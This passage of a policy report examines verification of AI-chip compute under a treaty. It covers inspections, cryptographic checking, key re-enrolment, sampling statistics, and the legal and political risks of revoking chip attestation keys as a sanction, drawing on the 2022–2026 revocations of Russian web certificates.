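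Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart, if State C lets them in. The IAEA's extra monitoring in Iran under the nuclear deal and a related protocol gives a rough idea of the cost. The agency put it at €10.4 million a year, or about 0.2% of the value of State C's chips. But a count shows only where the chips are, and chips in the right racks can still be used to train a forbidden model.

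State C could reduce that worry by restricting the connections between its chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry a finished model's output text to users but are too slow to combine many groups in one large training run. State C would need about 1,560 such groups. It could keep serving its users without showing inspectors any code. Better methods for training across slow links would weaken the limit.

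### Checking the work without trusting the chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, goes further and tries to establish what the chips computed. It treats every chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made it, so a revoked AI chip poses no special problem. The system works as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, and calculate fingerprints of it.
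2. The verifier receives only the fingerprints. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a sealed-off checking facility on its own site.
4. At least three separate sets of machines, trusted by the owner, the verifier and a third party respectively, repeat the computation.
5. If their results agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides. A disagreement triggers an investigation.

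The fingerprints commit the owner to its data in advance, so the owner cannot invent a harmless record after learning which sample the verifier wants. A fast but untrusted machine can do the heavy computing in step 4 because it is never given the owner's claimed result and so cannot copy it.

Under the draft's targets, the system would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the whole system yet, and Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably circumvent such monitoring devices until research has advanced substantially. The system also needs guards, cameras and spot checks on the cabling, and it can monitor only chips that the verifier knows about.

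Readers of the draft raised two serious objections. The first is that re-running work requires identical results, which a single unpredictable software component can prevent. The draft's author has exactly reproduced the output of a small language model, and the reader who raised this objection accepted that it was feasible for running finished models, though training remains harder. The second is that a mismatch could be a false alarm, caused by a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit rather than by cheating. If harmless mismatches are common, cheating could be mistaken for one of them, and the draft does not explain how the parties would tell the cases apart.

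Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the checking facility. In the draft's example, 200,000 chips, the size of State C's stock, answer 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more chips producing proofs, the owner could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers daily. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. That could still mean nearly five million forbidden answers a day. The estimate is also for a fairly small model, and one 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

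### New keys under supervision

Re-enrolment would let State C's chips attest again, provided that the flaw has a fix and the chips can store a new secret. Inspectors would have to be present to rule out impostors, and they could proceed in this order:

1. Match the chip to the treaty's register and check it for signs of tampering.
2. Clear the server's memory and install the corrected firmware.
3. Watch the chip generate a new key pair and record the public key.
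4. Have the treaty body certify that key, then seal the server or keep its building under watch.

For step 2, the low-trust draft describes filling a machine's memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them quickly and correctly, it has no spare room for hidden software. The draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their built-in drives, but experiments are at an early stage.

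If State C keeps eight chips in each server, it has 25,000 servers. Fifty teams that each process ten servers a day would finish in 50 days.

None of this helps if the chips' only secret is in fuses that nobody can rewrite. State C could instead attach a separate security processor with its own key to each chip or server. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* envisages a census of existing chips, followed by a recall of some of them for such a retrofit. The processor would attest to what it observes of the AI chip, so inspectors would have to make sure that State C could not bypass it.

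Replacement may be the only full solution for chips that State C cannot retrofit. State C could start with the chips for which it most needs working attestation. Replacing 40,000 chips, a fifth of its stock, would cost $1.2 billion. Inspectors would have to see the old chips destroyed or sealed. Otherwise, State C would have more computing power than before.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to open all 200,000 chips to look for tampering. If a share f of the chips has been tampered with and inspectors choose n at random, each choice misses with probability 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one tampered chip is

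1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 299, this gives 1 − 0.99^299, or just over 95%. Five teams that each examine ten chips a day could finish in six days. The required sample barely depends on the size of the fleet, so State A would need about the same number of inspections for its 500,000 chips. It depends heavily on how many chips a cheat has altered:

| Share tampered with | Number in State C's stock | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
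|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 29,956 |

When very few chips have been altered, the formula overstates the number of chips inspectors must examine, because it allows for picking the same chip twice. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip among the 200,000, they would have to examine 190,000.

This calculation holds only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, draw from it at random and can reach every chip they pick before State C swaps it for a clean one. Chips in a secret building would not be on the list. Inspectors must also recognise tampering whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, 299 inspections find a tampered chip with 78% probability, and they need 598 inspections to restore the probability to 95%. If State C extracted its keys with software that leaves no trace, no number of inspections will reveal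 it.

If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 299 from a fleet with no tampering will produce about three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 95%. The parties would need to examine the suspected chips a second time, more thoroughly, before they accused anyone.

Even a flawless sample with no altered chips would justify only 95% confidence that State C had altered fewer than 2,000 chips. Whether that is good enough depends on what the treaty aims to prevent, because the largest secret training runs need many thousands of chips, but one compromised chip may be enough to smuggle out a model.

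Sampling can still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. The low-trust draft uses a condition from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection times the penalty for being caught exceeds the gain. If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors check 299, the penalty need only be slightly larger than the gain. If 0.1% are altered, a sample of the same size has a 26% chance of including an altered chip, so the penalty must be almost four times the gain.

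### What the chips may do in the meantime

The treaty also has to specify whether and how State C may run its chips between the revocation and the point when another verification method is working. It could require State C to shut them down, let it run them under inspection, or allow a fixed grace period.

A requirement to stop favours State C's rivals, especially those with several chip models. It protects them fully against the chips they know about, but State C pays about $100 million a month for a flaw that may not be its fault. State B would have a strong incentive to look for flaws in State C's model and publish them when the timing suits it. State C would be tempted to hide chips from the register or keep quiet about a flaw it discovered, and its vendor would have a reason to do the same. More usefully, states would spread their purchases across several models.

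If chips may run under inspection, an honest State C keeps most of its computing power and the other states keep some assurance. However, State B might provoke a revocation to get inspectors into State C's data centres. State C might also delay replacing its keys if inspectors see less than the chips would have reported. The treaty body would need trained inspectors and equipment ready in advance. Without them, the chips would have to either shut down or run unchecked, as under the other two rules.

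A fixed grace period favours the owner, especially one that cheats. In 30 days, State C's stock provides 144 million chip-hours. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024. State C could therefore do more than four times that much computing before anyone checked. It might leak its own keys to trigger the grace period. An honest state gains time to arrange inspections, but may put them off until the last week.

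In 2022 the IAEA estimated that it might recover from a gap of three to four weeks. That is a precedent for tolerating a short interruption, but a poor guide to how long an interruption in chip attestation should be allowed to last. Centrifuges and uranium still exist after a gap, so inspectors can compare them with a state's declarations. A training run can leave behind only a file, which State C can copy and hide.

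The parties could instead limit how much unverified computing State C may do. If State C kept 20,000 chips running for 30 days and sealed the other 180,000, it would have 14.4 million unverified chip-hours, less than half of what was used to train the Llama model. The running chips could keep hospitals and other essential services online, and inspectors could unseal more as monitoring equipment came into operation. State C would have a reason to let the inspectors in quickly, and State B would gain less from provoking a revocation than under a complete stop. The parties would need to revise the cap regularly, because better training methods reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model.

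## Revocation as a sanction

A treaty body could also revoke a state's keys to punish or pressure it, even if nobody has stolen them. This is not known to have happened with AI chips, but governments and companies have used technical trust as a political tool in other cases. Certificate issuers have cut off Russian banks, Ukraine has asked the internet's administrators to disconnect Russian domains, and China has questioned NVIDIA about hidden controls in its chips. These cases concern websites and exports, so they are better evidence of how governments and companies behave than of what a state would lose if its chips could not attest.

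### Russian websites lose their certificates

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, certificate issuers revoked the certificates of Russian banks and began refusing orders for addresses ending in ".ru", according to EFF, a US digital rights organisation. A bank that loses its certificate can keep its servers running, but browsers warn visitors away or refuse to connect. In March 2022 the Russian government launched its own root key. No major browser trusts it, so Russians have to install it by hand or switch to a Russian browser.

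For four years hardly any site used the state root. IPinfo's *GlobalSign is Revoking SSL Certificates for Russian Websites* (2026) counted 17 sites with state certificates in June 2026, in a sample of about 165,000 ".ru" domains. Foreign issuers still served nearly everyone else. The large banks changed their minds only when those issuers began to run out, as Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) describes:

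| Period | Where the banks got certificates | Why they left |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2022 | DigiCert and Thawte | The issuers dropped sanctioned customers |
| 2022 to June 2026 | GlobalSign, a Japanese company | It began revoking sanctioned companies' certificates |
| June and July 2026 | HARICA, a Greek academic issuer | It refused to revoke, but the certificates were apparently gone by 27 July |
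| Late July 2026 | TrustAsia, a Chinese company | Seven banks left within days |
| From August 2026 | The Russian digital ministry | |

TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* (2026) attributes GlobalSign's decision to new industry rules, in force since 4 May, that require screening customers against US and European sanctions lists. HARICA, by contrast, argued that its certificates identify only a domain and that it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". The Greek supervisor referred the case to the national financial sanctions unit.

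The revocations also spread beyond the sanctioned banks. *HTTPS с геополитическим привкусом* (Antipov, 2026) reports that nine foreign issuers revoked 7,136 certificates of 620 Russian organisations between 5 June and 15 September. By November the total was about 11,000 certificates and 1,300 organisations, some of them on no sanctions list. TrustAsia, a Chinese issuer, accounted for 538 of the September total, so using a Chinese issuer did not guarantee protection. *У «дочек» российских компаний в СНГ массово отзывают SSL-сертификаты* (CNews, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Italian issuer Actalis revoked the certificates of almost twenty domains belonging to Sberbank's subsidiary in Belarus. Actalis gave the reason as "privilege withdrawn", a standard code that does not imply a stolen key.

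The sanction therefore disrupted its targets, but it also gave Russians a reason to install their government's root certificate, which the government had failed to persuade them to do. In July 2026 the digital ministry was urging citizens to install its certificates so that Russian sites would load, as Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reports. Whoever controls an installed root can vouch for any website, including a foreign email service, and the Russian state already controls equipment that carries its citizens' traffic. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* made this objection to the 2022 withdrawals. The objection looks stronger after 2026, because millions of bank customers now have a reason to install the root.

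### ICANN's refusal

On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. According to the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2022), he asked ICANN to remove Russia's country domains from the internet's central directory, help revoke the certificates of sites under those domains, and shut down the directory's servers in Russia. A similar letter went to RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe.

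ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN exists to keep the internet working and has no authority to impose sanctions. He said its globally agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, and that doing so would damage trust in the whole system of coordination. He also wrote that other organisations issue the certificates and that ICANN has no power to revoke them. RIPE NCC also refused.

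Removing Russia's domains would have affected far more people than those in its government. The DNS Research Federation points out that sites would have closed regardless of their politics, including those of independent media and civil society groups. In a debate on the mailing list of NANOG (2022), a network operators' group, one participant thought that Russians would still be able to read Western sites if ".ru" were dropped. Another quoted a paper's claim that a country's domain belongs to its internet users and not to its government. Revoking the keys of a state's AI chips could also affect people outside its government, since many of the chips might belong to companies, universities and hospitals.

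ICANN could refuse Ukraine's request because its rules gave it no power to grant it. Certificate issuers had less choice because they are companies that must obey sanctions law. A treaty could create a neutral body like ICANN to keep its revocation list. But if verifiers also relied on the chip vendor's status service, the vendor's home government could still order revocations there. The parties would need to be able to disregard any vendor revocation that came without technical evidence. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization (2025)* found that issuers based in the United States provide most website certificates in both the EU and the BRICS countries, which include Russia, China and India. The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of certificates.

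### China, NVIDIA and the Chip Security Act

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who had said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

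NVIDIA denied that its chips had a kill switch. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a permanent flaw, because hackers and hostile governments could learn to use it. He distinguished this from optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

The proposal that worried China was the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025. It is meant to stop smuggling, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes as large enough to undermine US export controls. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. The mechanisms listed in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) are audits at the buyer's site, certifications by a US company that controls the chips,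 location checks by timed signals, and other methods the government may approve. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that any one of these is enough, and criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for.

The Chip Security Act would not let the US government switch chips off. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause applies only to this bill's requirements and does not forbid a later law from going further.

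The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In July sources expected the Senate to add the bill to its annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee,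 signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed them.

China objected to the bill when it was still a proposal, and the proposal was only to locate chips, not disable them. A treaty that openly allowed other states to revoke keys as a punishment would give China a much stronger reason to object.

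### When revocation becomes a penalty

Since a revoked chip still computes, the harm to its owner depends on what else the treaty, or national laws, make conditional on attestation. Suppose the parties revoke the keys of all 500,000 of State A's chips:

| What depends on attestation | What State A loses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Other states' reason to believe its reports | At once |
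| Permission for large training runs | The legal right to run them, though its chips still can | At once |
| Access to foreign cloud services | Rented computing abroad | Within days |
| Chip imports | Replacements for worn-out chips | Over several years |
| An operating licence | The use of its own chips | When current licences run out |

Import controls are slow to take effect. If State A owns 500,000 chips that last five years, and normally replaces 100,000 a year, stopping its imports would leave it with 400,000 after one year and 300,000 after two. The delay would give State A time to settle the dispute, but also to finish a forbidden project or build a chip industry. Foreign cloud companies could close State A's accounts within days, but this would do little harm to a state that owns so many chips.

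An operating licence turns revocation into a shutdown. In the "offline licensing" scheme that Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, described in 2024, a chip works only while it has a valid licence for a limited amount of use. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence as a file. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would put a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it could enforce similar conditions. Revocation would work as follows:

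1. The owner asks the licence issuer for a new licence for a particular chip.
2. The issuer checks the revocation list and refuses if the chip's certificate is on it.
3. The chip keeps working until it has used up its current licence.
4. The secure processor then stops or slows the chip until it receives a new licence with a valid signature.

State A's chips would keep running until their current licences expired. If licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are evenly spread, the chips would have an average of 15 days left when the parties acted. Together they could run for 180 million chip-hours in that time, almost six times what Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B. Daily licences would cut this to 6 million chip-hours, but a failure at the issuer could then stop every chip in every state within a day.

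An engineer who can extract a chip's attestation key may also be able to disable its licence check. Refusing a licence would then restrain only the chips that nobody has tampered with. The threat of refusal is therefore most effective against a state that broke the rules without tampering with its chips, for example by running too large a training job and reporting it truthfully.

### What international law permits

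A state needs a legal justification for revoking keys for political reasons only if it has promised not to do so. If a treaty leaves each party free to decide whose reports it believes, State B can lawfully reject State A's reports, though doing so is unfriendly. If the treaty obliges parties to accept reports from registered chips, rejecting them for political reasons breaks that obligation, and State B needs a legal justification.

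One excuse is State A's own breach of the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to a "material" breach, meaning a rejection of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Forging attestations would almost certainly qualify, while sending them a week late would not. The other parties can then unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend it in relation to the violator without waiting for the rest. Any other party can also suspend it without waiting if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually illustrate this last provision with disarmament treaties.

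Suspending the whole treaty would be a strange way to punish State A, since it would also release State A from its limits on AI towards the states that suspended. Those states would do better to suspend only their duty to accept State A's reports. They would have to give three months' notice unless the case was especially urgent or the treaty had a faster procedure. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must also avoid acts during a suspension that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Permanently destroying the credibility of State A's chips would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

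The other excuse is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state tries to make a violator comply. Unlike suspension under Article 60, a countermeasure can respond to the breach of any international obligation, so a state could revoke another's keys over a trade or territorial dispute unless the chip treaty ruled this out. Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, State B must first call on State A to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, must not affect obligations on human rights or the use of force, and must end once State A complies. As far as possible, it must also allow State B to resume the obligation it suspended. The law is unsettled on whether states that have suffered no injury may also take countermeasures.

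The International Court of Justice applied these limits in the 1997 case over the dams on the Danube. After Hungary abandoned its part of the project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The court found that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure, because depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. It also said that a countermeasure has to be reversible because its aim is to bring the other state back into compliance.

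Suppose State A has forged reports from 1,000 of its chips. Revoking those keys is no countermeasure at all, since they are compromised and any sensible treaty would require it. Further measures are harder to justify:

| Measure against State A | Is it proportionate? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend its other 499,000 chips for 30 days | Perhaps, if the forgery casts doubt on them | Yes |
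| Permanently revoke all 500,000 | Very unlikely | Not if it is meant to be permanent |
| Refuse operating licences for all 500,000 | Only for a very serious breach | The chips can restart, but the lost work is gone |

Revoking keys as a sanction is easier to undo than revoking compromised keys, because the treaty body can issue new certificates for keys that nobody has extracted, unless verifiers have blocked the public keys. But a revocation that the parties announced as permanent may still be unlawful even if new certificates could reverse it, because the sanctioned state would have no reason to comply if compliance changed nothing. A state that wants to stay within the law should therefore suspend the keys instead and say what would end the suspension.

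Even a suspension can do irreversible harm if it stops chips from working. Hospitals, for example, could permanently lose services. Cloud customers in State C might also depend on State A's data centres. A countermeasure excuses State B's conduct only towards State A, so State C could claim compensation if the measure violated State C's rights. The same problem arises when chips from one batch are in more than one country.

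### The case for and against punishment by revocation

The main attraction of revocation as a sanction is its speed. Chrome blocked eMudhra's keys within two hours, while the return of UN sanctions on Iran took a month under a procedure designed to be quick. Revocation also uses no force and costs almost nothing to impose. If every chip has its own key, revocation can target one ministry's data centre without affecting universities. Trade sanctions are rarely that precise. Revocation is also a fitting punishment for a state that has forged reports, because it removes the credibility that the state abused.

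But a state that has just broken a treaty is the one the other parties most need to watch. If State B rejects everything State A's chips sign, it loses 499,000 reports that are probably genuine. Verifiers could still collect a suspended chip's reports as information, but State A would have little reason to keep sending reports that would not count as evidence of compliance. The loss is greatest when the dispute has nothing to do with AI. If the parties suspended State A's chips because it had invaded a neighbour, they would be discarding reports they had no reason to doubt, in the middle of a crisis.

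Political revocation also encourages states to build separate roots. Russia had its own root ready when its banks ran out of foreign issuers, and they adopted it within days. Supporters could point out that the root had almost no users for the four years before that, and that states under export controls develop their own chips anyway. Foreign verifiers would not trust a separate root for AI chips, just as foreign browsers do not trust Russia's. This would harm the treaty because State A would move its computing to chips that no other party can check.

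Using revocation as a sanction would also raise suspicion of revocations that really are technical, and HARICA's experience in July 2026 shows how easily this arises. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *HARICA* (2026), an entry in Mozilla's public tracker, HARICA recounts revoking 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes on 20 July. Nobody had lost a key, but HARICA's published policy still contained a deadline, since postponed by Google, for removing a certificate field, so the certificates met Google's rules but broke HARICA's own. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) reports that on 25 July HARICA revoked another large set over a second departure from its policy, including certificates that customers had only just renewed because of the first.

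HARICA was also under pressure to cut off Russian banks during those weeks. Antipov's article on the sanctions lists the mass revocations of 20 and 25 July among the blows to Russian sites and does not mention the technical faults. Someone who knew only the dates could not tell whether a Russian bank had lost its certificate because of sanctions, the wording, or both. State A would face the same uncertainty if verifiers withdrew trust from its chip model during a diplomatic dispute, and it would probably assume the reason was political.

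Punishment would also discourage owners from admitting that a key had leaked. An owner who expects a new certificate and perhaps an inspection may report a missing chip promptly, but one who expects to lose imports or operating licences may keep quiet, which leaves a stolen key in use. This objection holds as long as technical revocations and penalties have the same consequences.

On balance, revocation is a poor general-purpose sanction. There is a reasonable argument for it when a state has forged attestations, but the parties can then revoke or suspend the affected chips on technical grounds. A separate power to punish is needed mostly when the chips' reports are still reliable and therefore worth keeping.

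### Revocations that someone provokes

A rule that every leaked key must be revoked lets anyone who holds a key force its revocation by leaking it. In 2018 Trustico, a British reseller of web certificates, asked the issuer DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates belonging to Trustico's customers. When DigiCert asked for evidence that the keys were compromised, Trustico's chief executive emailed it about 23,000 of the customers' private keys, which compromised them. DigiCert then had to revoke those certificates within 24 hours, and the customers had to replace them.

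The web's revocation rules apply whatever the reporter's motive. Mozilla Bugzilla's *SHECA*, an incident report from a Chinese issuer, quotes a rule that makes even a proven method of exposing a customer's private key a ground for revocation. HARICA's first mass revocation also began with an outsider's report, and the certificates were revoked less than five days later. The reporter may simply have cared about compliance. In August, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), someone demanded that HARICA revoke tens or hundreds of thousands more certificates over a sentence about duplicate names. HARICA disagreed and did not treat the sentence as a reason to revoke.

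Under a treaty, State B could buy or steal one of State C's chips, extract the key and publish it anonymously. The gain depends on how many chips share the key:

| What State B leaks | Chips State C loses | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| The key of one chip | 1 | $30,000 |
| A batch key | 100,000 | $3 billion |
| A method that works on the whole model | 200,000 | $6 billion |

A thief could use the same threat for extortion. If the treaty required unattestable chips to shut down, losing 100,000 chips would cost State C about $1.6 million a day, again assuming a five-year chip life. Avoiding a month's shutdown would therefore be worth nearly $50 million to it. A government might be tempted to pay, but this would be a bad bargain because the thief could keep a copy of the key and State C would be hiding a compromise from the other parties.

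If State B leaks a key, it can no longer use that key to forge reports that incriminate State C. A leak therefore makes most sense when State B wants immediate disruption, such as during a race to finish a new AI model or just before a vote on a disputed inspection.

A deliberately leaked key should still be revoked, because the next forger to use it may have no connection to the person who leaked it. The treaty can reduce the disruption by requiring one key per chip and letting affected chips keep running under inspection. It could also offer a confidential channel for researchers who find flaws, and forbid parties to extract, buy or publish one another's keys. The ban would not stop criminals, and if State B used a criminal as a go-between, State B would be hard to identify.

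### Safeguards against political use

The simplest safeguard is to let the treaty body revoke keys only for listed technical reasons. The standard reason codes already distinguish key compromise from "privilege withdrawn", the code Actalis used, so the treaty could allow the first and leave out the second. Mozilla (2026) wants issuers to keep the codes for serious security problems reliable so that browsers can enforce those revocations more strictly. But whoever enters a code can enter a false one or use a true one as a pretext. As HARICA's case showed, a determined critic can find a paperwork fault that affects tens of thousands of certificates, and State B's allies might look for such faults only in State A's chips. Requiring the body to check all parties' chips for the same fault would make this selective searching harder.

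Publishing the evidence for each revocation would let states judge it for themselves. A signature made with a copied key is easy to publish, but the best evidence of a flaw in a chip model may be a working attack, and publishing that would help forgers exploit every chip of that model. The treaty body could show the attack to experts from each state in confidence, but State A would then be relying on experts whose conclusions it could not check in public. Genuine evidence also does not reveal motive, because an attacker can create it to provoke a revocation.

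Penalties should follow a legal process separate from revocation. One body would decide whether a key is compromised, and another would decide whether a state has broken the treaty and what penalty to impose. The second body would have no access to the revocation list, so votes on punishment could not affect it. This separation would fail if national export rules or licence issuers automatically refused any chip that cannot attest, because revoking a key for technical reasons would then punish the chip's owner without any finding of fault. Those rules would need to treat a state that lost attestation through no fault of its own differently from one found to have cheated.

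State A should also be able to appeal to a tribunal that none of the parties controls. A technical revocation should stay in force during the appeal so that a stolen key is not put back into use, although this would harm a wrongly accused state. If State A's 500,000 chips were idle during a six-month appeal, the lost computing would be worth about $1.5 billion. The tribunal could order State B to pay compensation, which it might refuse to do, or allow the chips to run under inspection.

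Any suspension without proof of compromise should expire automatically, perhaps after 30 days, but expiry is a weak protection if renewal becomes routine. The EU's main economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all member states agree to extend them, and for a decade the members extended them every time. Revocation of a key that someone has extracted cannot expire, because the thief's copy would still work after 30 days. Parties that wanted a lasting sanction would therefore have a motive to claim that a key had been compromised.
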